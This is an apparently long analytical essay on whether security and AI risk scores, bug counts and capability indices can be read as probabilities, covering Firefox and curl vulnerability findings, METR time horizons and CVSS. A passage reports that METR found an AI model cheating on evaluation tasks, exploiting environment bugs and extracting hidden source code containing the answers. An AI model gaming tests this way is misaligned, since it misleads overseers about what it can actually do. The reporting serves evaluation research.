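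Nobody can check whether a phrase like "very low risk" is calibrated. Suppose a company says each of 20 models has a "very low" risk of causing some disaster, and one of them causes it. If "very low" meant 1%, there was an 18% chance of at least one disaster, and the company may have been unlucky. If it meant 0.1%, the chance was only 2%, and the company's judgement looks poor.

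## Whether the numbers lie on a scale that can become a probability

"Moderate" risk is worse than "low" risk, but the words don't show by how much. A company could replace them with the numbers 2 and 1 without adding information, but readers would then be tempted to average the numbers or call one risk twice the other. Whether that arithmetic makes sense depends on the kind of scale the numbers lie on.

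### Four kinds of scale

In the 1930s, a committee of British scientists spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness. Their disagreement was mainly about what "measure" meant. To resolve this, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by how much people can change the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Example | What people can claim |
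|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any swap of labels | Football shirt numbers | These two are different |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | This one is harder |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | These two rises are equal |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | This one is twice as long |

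On this view, a statement is meaningful only if it stays true after every permitted change of scale. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test, because 20°C and 10°C convert to 68°F and 50°F, and 68 is not twice 50. "It warmed as much from 10°C to 20°C as from 20°C to 30°C" is meaningful, because both rises convert to 18 degrees Fahrenheit and so remain equal.

Stevens later put counts and probabilities in a stricter group, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls "absolute" scales. These scales allow no transformation of their values, so choosing different units can't turn a 20% chance into a 40% chance. Converting a score on a looser scale into a probability therefore requires information that the score doesn't contain.

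### Averages that depend on the labels

Suppose testers grade flaws as 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. These grades are ordinal unless someone shows that the step from low to medium equals the step from medium to high. The labels 1, 10 and 100 would work just as well because they keep the same order.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Three medium | Two low, one high |
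| Average with labels 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Average with labels 1, 10, 100 | 10 | 34 |
| Median grade | Medium | Low |

System A looks worse with the first labels, and system B looks worse with the second. The median puts A ahead with both, so comparing medians is meaningful in Stevens's sense. But the median doesn't reflect how bad B's one high-severity flaw is, which may be what the owner most needs to know. The question of whether equal steps mean equal differences also applies to finer scores such as CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws.

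Scores from AI judges can go wrong in a similar way. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges' scores with those of human workers and proves that a judge can rank every answer to a task correctly while its average score for the task is far off. For example, workers might give three answers 4, 5 and 6 out of 9, while the judge gives them 6, 7 and 8. An employer who accepts AI for tasks with an average score of at least 6 would accept it based on the judge's average of 7, but not based on the workers' average of 5.

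Statisticians have disputed Stevens's rule ever since he proposed it. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, reports the common objection that statistical methods make assumptions about how numbers are distributed but not about the type of scale. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who rely on the four types ignore long-standing criticisms. Stevens himself admitted that averaging ordinal grades often gives "fruitful results" and thought banning it would serve no good purpose.

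Hand tries to settle the dispute by distinguishing researchers who want numbers that represent real relations between things from those who only want numbers that predict well. If the average of the 1, 2, 3 grades predicted break-ins, an insurer could use it without worrying about whether the steps were equal. This is a good defence of averaging, but only for people who have records of break-ins. Without such records, nobody has a reason to prefer one set of labels, and the choice of labels determines which system looks worse.

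### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid that combines grades for likelihood and severity into a priority. The European code of practice allows companies to use one for AI. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed such grids mathematically and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

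A hypothetical company grades hazards on a two-by-two grid, dividing likelihood at 50% a year and losses at $500,000. It rates a hazard "high" if both are above their thresholds, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is.

| Hazard | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | $990,000 | $980,100 | High |
| B | 51% | $510,000 | $260,100 | High |
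| C | 35% | $400,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| D | 65% | $100,000 | $65,000 | Medium |
| E | 10% | $650,000 | $65,000 | Medium |

Hazards A and B get the same rating although A's expected loss is almost four times B's. More seriously, C gets the lowest rating although its expected loss is more than twice that of D or E. If the company had to choose between C and D, it would do better to toss a coin than to follow the grid. Cox warns of this "worse-than-random" result when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, as they are for C, D and E. Security risks often follow this pattern, since small frauds are common and huge thefts are rare.

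*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox and colleagues that uses a US military standard to compare two hazards. In the first, an ounce of fuel leaks five times an hour. In the second, 10 pounds leak once a week. The standard's grid would arguably rate the first hazard medium and the second high, but the first leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

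Some organisations multiply a hazard's likelihood grade by its severity grade, so the result again depends on the numbers used to label the grades. On a scale of 1 to 3, a hazard with likelihood 3 and severity 1 scores 3, and a hazard with 2 for both scores 4. If the top grade is labelled 5 instead of 3, the first hazard scores 5 and ranks above the second.

A risk matrix works better if each grade stands for a stated range. If each likelihood grade covers frequencies ten times those of the grade below, and each severity grade covers losses ten times as large, then adding the two grades ranks hazards roughly as multiplying frequency by loss would. Two hazards in the same cell could still differ in that product by a factor of almost 100.

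Krisper would abandon matrices and have analysts estimate ranges and probability distributions, much as SaferAI does. Cox recommends only that people use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. SaferAI's experience somewhat supports Krisper, because a matrix could have put its experts' very different estimates in the same cell and hidden their disagreement.

### Counts, and what to divide them by

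Bug counts have a true zero and equal units. Stevens calls counting the foremost ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that the 81 vulnerabilities curl's maintainers confirmed in 2026 are more than twice the 35 that Aisle found. But a count has no natural maximum and no obvious denominator, so it is not a proportion, let alone a probability.

Whether flaws are counted per line of code or per hour of testing can change which program looks worse. Suppose testers find 80 flaws in a program of 200,000 lines after 1,000 hours, and 40 flaws in a program of 50,000 lines after 2,000 hours. The first program has 0.4 flaws per thousand lines and the second has 0.8. But the testers found 8 flaws per hundred hours in the first and 2 in the second. Neither rate is the chance of a break-in, which also depends on who attacks and on which flaws remain.

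### A capability index has no true zero

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It uses the same curve as item response theory, which Stewart and colleagues applied to HarmBench, but with each model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its results on single items:

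score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α the slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, the researchers could compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Only the difference between *C* and *D* matters in this formula. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving α. The data don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so people have to choose both. In the paper, zero is the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

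Ratios of index values are therefore meaningless. GPT-5's score is 1.15 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public index, but between 1.3 and 1.5 times in the paper, depending on the version of Sonnet. Comparisons of differences stay the same when the zero and unit change. In the paper, o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it would still be halfway if the researchers had put zero somewhere else.

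Even differences on the index depend partly on the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well (the two versions explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores). On the S-shaped curve with α at 1, a rise from 50% to 73% is the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. On the straight line, the first gain is about one and a half times the second. The index is probably best seen as an approximate interval scale, most trustworthy where models score well away from 0% and 100%.

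*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) grades questions from 0 to 5 and beyond on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning. It designs the grades as ratio scales, on which 0 means no demand and level 6 is meant to be twice as demanding as level 3. Each level stands for a roughly tenfold drop in the share of people who could answer, so a correct answer is about a thousand times rarer at level 6 than at level 3. The zero has a clear meaning, but "twice" holds only for people who accept measuring demand in these tenfold steps.

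### Months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applied a modified version of the group's method to about fifteen hacking benchmarks. On the resulting Cyber-ECI, Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

"Months ahead" is a good way to report such an index because it doesn't depend on the units. If the trend rises by 1.5 points a month and a model is 10.5 points above it, the lead is 7 months. Doubling all the scores makes the trend 3 points a month and the gap 21 points, so the lead is still 7 months.

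The figure still depends on other choices, including which benchmarks are used. Most of them test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI found clear evidence of a jump in that skill, but not in finding new flaws. The best models had already come close to the maximum score on every benchmark it knew of for finding new flaws. Epoch AI also had to guess how many tasks in some benchmarks are possible. For ExploitGym, it treated 65% as the maximum achievable score, though it reports that any figure from 50% up gives similar results.

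A lead of 7 months measures how early an ability arrived. A defender could use it to decide how soon to start patching faster, but not to work out how many more attacks to expect.

### Hours, and the tasks that run out

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. Unlike a capability index, it has units and a true zero, so ten hours is twice five hours. However, doubling the time horizon need not double the danger. The two kinds of score also give very different impressions of the same progress. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, a model at 150 is only 7% higher on the index than one at 140, but its time horizon is about four times as long.

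A time horizon has no upper limit, but testers have a limited number of long tasks. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, maintains the best-known set. In its January update, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so estimates in that range can shift a lot with the results on a few tasks. Mythos Preview had already reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

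OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how large such shifts can be. METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

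| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The interval in the second row is very wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

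How to score cheating depends on what the score is meant to measure. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do the work should count cheating as failure. A criminal wouldn't care how the model reached a goal, which is a reason to count some cheating as success, but a bug in METR's test environment wouldn't exist in a real attack. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, basing this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI rather than on any of the three time horizons.

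### Fitting a link to outcomes

An analyst who knows what happened in past cases can turn an unbounded score into a probability with a link function. The most common one is the logistic link:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × s)))

Here *s* is the score, and the analyst chooses *a* and *b* to fit the outcomes. For any score, *p* stays between 0 and 1. Suppose 1% of systems with a score of 20 were broken into within a year, and 5% of systems with a score of 40. With *a* at about −6.25 and *b* at about 0.083, the formula matches both figures and predicts break-ins at 21.5% of systems with a score of 60.

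The link also works when the score's zero and unit are arbitrary. If somebody doubles all the scores, the analyst can halve *b* and get the same probabilities. So a score doesn't need to lie on a ratio scale to become a probability, but the analyst does need outcomes.

Ordinal grades can be converted to probabilities without a formula. If attackers exploited 1% of low-severity flaws, 4% of medium ones and 20% of high ones, those percentages are the estimates. They also settle the earlier comparison between the two systems. The expected number of exploited flaws is 0.12 for system A, which has three medium flaws, and 0.22 for system B, which has two low and one high, so B is worse.

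The difficulty comes when the analyst applies a link to scores higher than any in the records. Here are two links that are almost identical at low scores:

Link 1: p = 1 / (1 + e^(7 − 0.1s))

Link 2: p = 0.2 / (1 + 0.2 × e^(7 − 0.1s))

Link 2 never rises above 20%. That shape would be right if, for instance, no model could overcome the defences of four in five targets.

| Score | Link 1 | Link 2 |
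|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 20 | 0.67% | 0.65% |
| 40 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 60 | 27% | 13% |
| 80 | 73% | 19% |
| 100 | 95% | 20% |

Records of 1,000 attacks at a score of 0 and another 1,000 at a score of 20 would not help in choosing between link 1 and link 2, which predict totals of 7.6 and 7.4 successes. At a score of 80, the same number of attacks would produce about 730 successes under one link and 190 under the other. New AI models often score higher than all earlier ones, so the links' predictions tend to differ in the cases people care about most.

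Links can work very well when there are many outcomes to fit them to. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses its demand grades to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer a given question correctly. It fits a more flexible method than the logistic formula to the models' results on about 16,000 questions. On new questions from the same benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on average. Discrimination was 0.84, where random scoring would give 0.5.

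On unseen benchmarks, the average gap grew to about 4 points and discrimination fell to 0.75. These results are still respectable and show that people can turn scores into calibrated probabilities. But the method predicted correct answers, which researchers can observe thousands of times a day, unlike harm from AI.

### Losses with no average

A score with no upper or lower limit can still be converted by a link function into a value between 0 and 1, because the lack of limits is only a feature of the measuring scale. If the harm itself has no upper limit, however, "expected damage" can be meaningless even when every probability is known exactly.

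Many kinds of loss have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme losses are far more common than under a bell curve. The simplest heavy tail is a power law:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^k

Here *m* is the smallest loss that counts, and *k* is the exponent. People call such losses scale-free because making the loss ten times larger divides the probability by the same number, however large the loss is.

If the smallest loss is $1 million and the exponent is 1, then 90% of incidents cost between $1 million and $10 million, 9% cost between $10 million and $100 million, 0.9% cost between $100 million and $1 billion, and so on. Incidents in each band are a tenth as common as those in the band before but cost ten times as much, so each band adds the same amount to the average, about $2.3 million. The bands never end, so the average is infinite. If the exponent is below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

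Real losses have some upper limit, but with a low exponent the average depends mostly on where that limit is. With an exponent of 0.7, the average loss is about $24 million if anything over $1 billion counts as $1 billion, and about $208 million if the limit is $1 trillion. Few analysts could say which limit is right, yet the choice would change the result of a chain like SaferAI's almost ninefold, because the chain multiplies by the average damage per successful attack.

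The probability of exceeding a given loss is much more stable. With either limit, 4% of incidents cost more than $100 million. At ten independent incidents a year, the chance of at least one that would cost more than $1 billion is about 8%. Krisper recommends reporting risk as a loss exceedance curve, which gives the probability of exceeding each size of loss. Managers can then compare the curve with the losses they will tolerate at each probability. Kaplan and Garrick likewise prefer to describe risk as "probability and consequence" rather than as the product of the two.

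Data breaches are the best-known case in computer security. In 2010 Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette reported that the number of personal records lost per breach followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, which would make the average infinite. In 2016 Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest concluded that breach sizes follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. This distribution also has a heavy tail, but its average is finite. They found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over the previous decade, and attributed the apparent growth to the occasional huge breaches that a heavy tail produces.

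Also in 2016, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette fitted a power law with an upper limit and put the largest possible breach at about 200 million records. Yahoo later disclosed that a 2013 breach had affected all 3 billion of its accounts. This is a strong reason to distrust estimates of the upper limit and any average that depends on them. A power law and a lognormal can look almost the same over the sizes with plenty of data and differ mainly for the few largest breaches, so the Yahoo case doesn't settle which curve is right.

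The number of records also doesn't directly measure harm. If the cost of a breach grew only with the square root of the number of records, a breach 100 times larger would cost 10 times as much. An exponent of 0.7 for records would then become 1.4 for dollars, and the average cost would be finite even though the average number of records would not be.

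## Whether the number of bugs found shows how much danger remains

The number of flaws that people find in a program depends partly on how many it has. It also depends on how long they search, how skilled they are and what they agree to count as one flaw. If a program has *N* flaws and a search has a probability *d* of detecting each of them, then on average:

flaws found = N × d

flaws left = N × (1 − d)

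If a search finds 420 flaws in a program, it may have caught 84% of 500 flaws and left 80, or caught 4.2% of 10,000 and left 9,580. Nobody can tell which from the count alone.

### Firefox in April 2026

Mozilla fixed 258 security bugs in its Firefox browser in 2025, an average of 21.5 a month, according to figures that Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, took from a Mozilla chart. It fixed 76 in March 2026 and 423 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that some of the April bugs were found by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which ones make it misbehave.

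| Source | Bugs fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| **Total** | **423** |

Nothing suggests that Firefox became less safe in April. Mozilla published details of twelve of the bugs, including one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. People had been browsing with those bugs for years, so Firefox had been less safe than they might have inferred from its earlier bug counts.

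The search had changed. The models had improved, and Mozilla had built a system that let them write and run test cases to check suspected bugs, with many copies working on different files at once. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Because skill and effort rose together, we can't tell from the count how much each contributed. Even the bugs from outside reports, fuzzing and other methods came to about 78, more than three times the 2025 average for all sources, though some of the outside reporters may have been using AI too.

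Firefox probably did become safer once users installed the updates, but the number of bugs found is a poor guide to how much safer. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Mozilla assigns this rating from the symptoms of a crash, such as a program using memory it has already freed. It generally doesn't build an exploit to test whether an attacker could use the bug, but assumes that anyone might with enough effort. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix, but it means nobody has shown that all 180 bugs were usable in an attack.

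One serious bug is also usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because the browser runs web pages inside a "sandbox" that limits what they can reach. An attacker typically needs one bug to take control inside the sandbox and another to get out. If a browser has ten bugs of the first kind and five of the second, and any pair works, there are 50 possible attacks. Fixing nine bugs of the first kind would still leave five attacks, while fixing all five of the second kind would leave none, even though it takes fewer fixes.

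Some of the best security work doesn't show up in a bug count. After researchers escaped the sandbox by tampering with certain internal objects, Mozilla froze those objects by default. Mozilla's logs record many failed attempts by the AI models to use this route.

Fixing a bug can temporarily increase the danger, because a published fix can help attackers find the bug before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, compromised six recent Firefox releases by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

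Mozilla doesn't think it has found all the bugs. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that another company's model had found 81 more. The share of high-severity bugs had also barely changed, from 66% of the 271 in April to 65% of the 167 flaws that Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists for the release of 27 October. If the serious bugs had been running out first, that share would probably have fallen. This is only weak evidence that they weren't, because the April group includes only bugs that one model found.

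### What counts as one flaw

Many published counts are counts of CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. Mozilla used to group the bugs its own staff had found, and Firefox 150 had three such groups, containing 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Anyone counting CVEs would have counted these 316 bugs as three. (The total is higher than 271 because it includes bugs that Mozilla found in other ways.)

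Mozilla has since changed its rule and now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. The October release therefore looks worse by CVE count than Firefox 150, although Firefox 150 fixed almost twice as many bugs. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because software makers don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover themselves, and some browser makers never do. Braun and Kerschbaumer conclude that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

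Curl's rising bar for low-severity vulnerabilities has the opposite effect, so given the same discoveries over 2026, the count would have risen at Mozilla and fallen at curl.

### Short lists and empty lists

In May 2026 the model that had found 271 bugs in Firefox produced a list of only five for curl. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports that the maintainers confirmed one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counts all four as false positives.)

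Curl is much smaller than Firefox, with about 176,000 lines of code, and other people had already searched it heavily. In the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, so the easier bugs were gone. A short list of bugs is more reassuring when it comes from a strong searcher, so it would have been reasonable to think that curl had few flaws left.

The following months didn't support that conclusion. According to Aisle, Stenberg's post prompted a lot of searching for bugs, and curl's next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record at the time. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes how the company then ran its own tool and sent 29 reports, six of which became low-severity CVEs within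 days. Fort was promoting a product, but curl's maintainers decided which findings were real.

Then in September Anthropic's OSS Scanner found a flaw in curl that is one of only three high-severity vulnerabilities the project has published since 2021. Stenberg explains that a malicious server could, under rare conditions, use it to make curl run the attacker's code. The flaw was a memory-safety error, and the May scan had reported none of those, so the scan missed it unless somebody introduced it over the summer. One tool's failure to find serious flaws is therefore weak evidence that a program has none, even when the tool is very good.

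Curl also received almost no vulnerability reports in July, when its maintainers took a break from them. The only exception was one email, which Stenberg ignored. The lack of reports doesn't show that curl was safer that month.

A rising count can be just as misleading. Stenberg complains that AI models now find problems by combining curl's options in ways nobody is likely to use. An attacker who runs a malicious server controls what it sends, but not which options an app's programmer has set. The extra flaws people find by searching harder may matter less on average, so the danger may grow more slowly than the count.

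### The rise across 21 organisations

Epoch AI looked for a pattern beyond single projects such as Firefox and curl. It counted high and critical CVEs at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching. Anthropic's programme offered these organisations up to $100 million in credits for its models. One of the organisations, Palo Alto Networks, said the newest models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. At that speed, a company would report many more flaws a month even if the models were no better than people at spotting any particular flaw.

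Suppose an organisation switched to a newer model, spent ten times as much on searching, and found 3.6 times as many flaws. It would have found 64% fewer flaws per dollar, which might mean that the newer model was worse or that the easy flaws were running out. Giving both models the same code and the same budget would show which searches better, but estimating what both missed would require another method.

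### Estimating the chance of finding something new

Residual risk is the danger from flaws that testing has not found. Statisticians have a way of estimating one part of it, which Alan Turing devised while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good later published. The Good–Turing estimate uses *f₁*, the number of flaws that have turned up exactly once, and *n*, the number of tests:

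P(next test reveals something new) ≈ f₁ / n

To see why it works, we can pick any one of the tests and treat it as the last. It would have revealed a new flaw only if no other test had found that flaw, meaning the flaw was seen exactly once. If each test reveals at most one flaw, *f₁* of the *n* tests found such a flaw.

Suppose 100,000 tests reveal 30 different flaws, 12 of which turn up only once. The chance that the next test reveals a new flaw is about 12 in 100,000, or one in 8,300. If only 3 of the 30 had turned up just once, the chance would be about one in 33,000. The number of flaws found is the same in both cases, but in the second the tests are mostly finding the same flaws again, which suggests that this kind of testing has little left to find.

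Marcel Böhme applied the idea to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018). He treats testing like an ecologist's survey of species, where each input may belong to a species nobody has seen before. A species can be a flaw or something harmless, such as a new path through the program's code, so the method is useful even when fuzzing has found no flaws. If triggering a flaw would also count as seeing a new species, the chance that the next input reveals a flaw can't be higher than the chance that it reveals a new species.

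For example, if 100 million inputs have triggered no flaw, but 200 paths through the code have each been reached exactly once, the chance that the next input triggers a flaw is at most about two in a million. But a fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs a second would typically reach a new path in about eight minutes.

In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme proposes that certification companies set a maximum residual risk for software. An estimate of this risk covers only attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. It also measures only the chance of finding a flaw, so it can't distinguish one flaw triggered by one input in a million from a thousand flaws each triggered by one input in a billion.

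### Comparing two teams

Capture–recapture can estimate how many flaws there are. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. For software, two teams search the same program separately. If the first finds *n₁* flaws, the second finds *n₂*, and *m* flaws are on both lists, then the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 30% of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about 30% of all flaws, which makes the total about 100. Together the teams have found 58 different flaws, leaving about 42 undiscovered. Because the overlap is so small, the estimate could be off by chance alone, and the true total could be anywhere from about 65 to 130. If the teams had found 24 flaws in common, the estimated total would be only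 50, with four undiscovered.

The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 2% chance of finding any given hard one. On average each team finds 44 flaws, and 32 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 60, so the teams would think only about four flaws remained, when there would be about 194, nearly all of them hard.

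The opposite error occurs when teams look in different places. If one examines only the code that reads web addresses and the other only the code that handles encryption, their lists won't overlap, and the formula gives an infinite total.

The published Firefox figures can't be used for this calculation because GPT-6 Cyber's 81 flaws don't overlap with the 271 from Mythos Preview, which Mozilla had already fixed. Researchers could instead give GPT-6 Cyber the version of Firefox from before the fixes, without letting it see them, and count how many of the 271 it finds again. If it found 200 flaws, including 100 of the 271, the estimated total would be 542. If the two models tend to notice the same kinds of mistake, the true total would be higher than this estimate.

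### Searchers who learn

Good–Turing assumes that every test is a random draw from the same source, but most modern fuzzers learn from earlier tests. They save inputs that reach new parts of the code and try variations on them. Suppose a flaw lies behind three checks, and one random input in 1,000 gets past each. A fuzzer that doesn't learn would need about a billion inputs to reach the flaw. One that saves its progress at each check might need about 3,000, so its early tests would make the flaw look far harder to reach than it was. In 2021 Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found that estimates designed for fuzzers that don't learn substantially understate the risk when applied to fuzzers that do. They developed new estimates to correct for this.

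People and AI models adapt even more. Stenberg notes that as soon as curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, researchers use their models to look for similar mistakes, so each discovery changes where people search next.

Mozilla's system also discards bugs it already knows about, which saves its engineers' time but loses the record of how many times each bug was found, which the Good–Turing formula uses. If 5,000 searches produced 271 bugs and the record showed each bug once, the formula would give a 5.4% chance that the next search would find a new bug, even if the searches had found every bug dozens of times. To use the method, Mozilla would have to run independent searches and keep the duplicates.

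### Attackers who search differently

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the search method it was based on. One of the Firefox bugs appeared only when a web page contained a table with more than 65,535 rows and an unusual setting. Fuzzers had missed it for years, presumably because they almost never produced such a page. A Good–Turing estimate from those years of fuzzing could have been tiny, and accurate for anyone using the same fuzzers. But it would not have applied to a model that can read the code and work out what would break it.

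Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* compares the arrival of AI bug hunting to the early days of fuzzing, and says that widely used software probably has a large backlog of newly discoverable bugs. New methods like this are the most serious difficulty for estimating residual risk in security, because testers can estimate what their own methods would find with more time, but attackers may use a method the testers don't have.

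### Red-teaming language models

Good–Turing is used in the theory of language models, though not to measure their security. In 2023 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved, under certain assumptions, that a calibrated model must make up arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

Red teams could apply the estimate to harmful answers. Suppose testers make 2,000 independent attempts to get a harmful answer and 50 succeed. They sort the successes into 20 kinds of failure, eight of which occur only once. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about 8 in 2,000, or 0.4%.

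The result depends on how the testers define a kind of failure. If they drew finer distinctions, they might have 25 kinds seen only once, and the estimate would rise to 1.25% without any change in the model. Software engineers can use a fairly natural rule and count two crashes as the same bug if one patch fixes both. Retraining a language model rarely gives such a clear boundary, since it can remove some examples of a failure and leave others that look almost the same.

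Red-teamers also adapt, as bug hunters do, so their attempts are not a random sample. The estimate would be more trustworthy if testers randomly sampled real conversations and listed the failure types in advance. It would then apply to ordinary users, but not to attackers.

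## Whether software severity scores and ratings predict attacks

A bug count gives every flaw equal weight, but few companies can fix all their flaws at once. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites estimates that companies fix about 16% of vulnerabilities a month, and that attackers have been seen exploiting only about 5% of those published. Companies could keep up if they knew which 5% to fix, but many set priorities by severity score instead. Security firms record real attacks, so researchers can compare these scores with outcomes, which they can rarely do for AI.

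### How a CVSS score works

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. Version 4 came out in 2023, but most of the research concerns version 3, in which a rater answers eight multiple-choice questions.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? (AV) | Any network, a neighbouring network, the machine itself, physical contact |
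| Does it need conditions the attacker can't control? (AC) | No, yes |
| What privileges must the attacker already have? (PR) | None, low, high |
| Does a user have to do something? (UI) | No, yes |
| Does the damage reach beyond the flawed component? (S) | No, yes |
| How badly do confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) suffer? | None, low or high for each |

The answers can combine in 2,592 ways. Each answer stands for a fixed number, and if the damage stays within the flawed component, the formula is:

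impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

base score = impact + exploitability

The result is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place, and a flaw with no impact scores 0. Heartbleed, a flaw from 2014, let anyone on the internet read a server's memory. It badly damaged confidentiality but nothing else, so its impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. It gets the highest rating on every measure of ease of attack, so its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The total of 7.48 rounds up to 7.5.

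*Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017) points out that Heartbleed scored only 5.0 under version 2 of CVSS. The flaw's rating rose from medium (4.0 to 6.9) to high (7.0 to 8.9) because FIRST had changed the scoring system.

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". Users can add information about current threats and their own systems. Version 4 labels a score "CVSS-B" if it uses only the base answers. But other organisations have written base scores into their rules. According to FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1, shops that process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more.

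### Where the formula comes from

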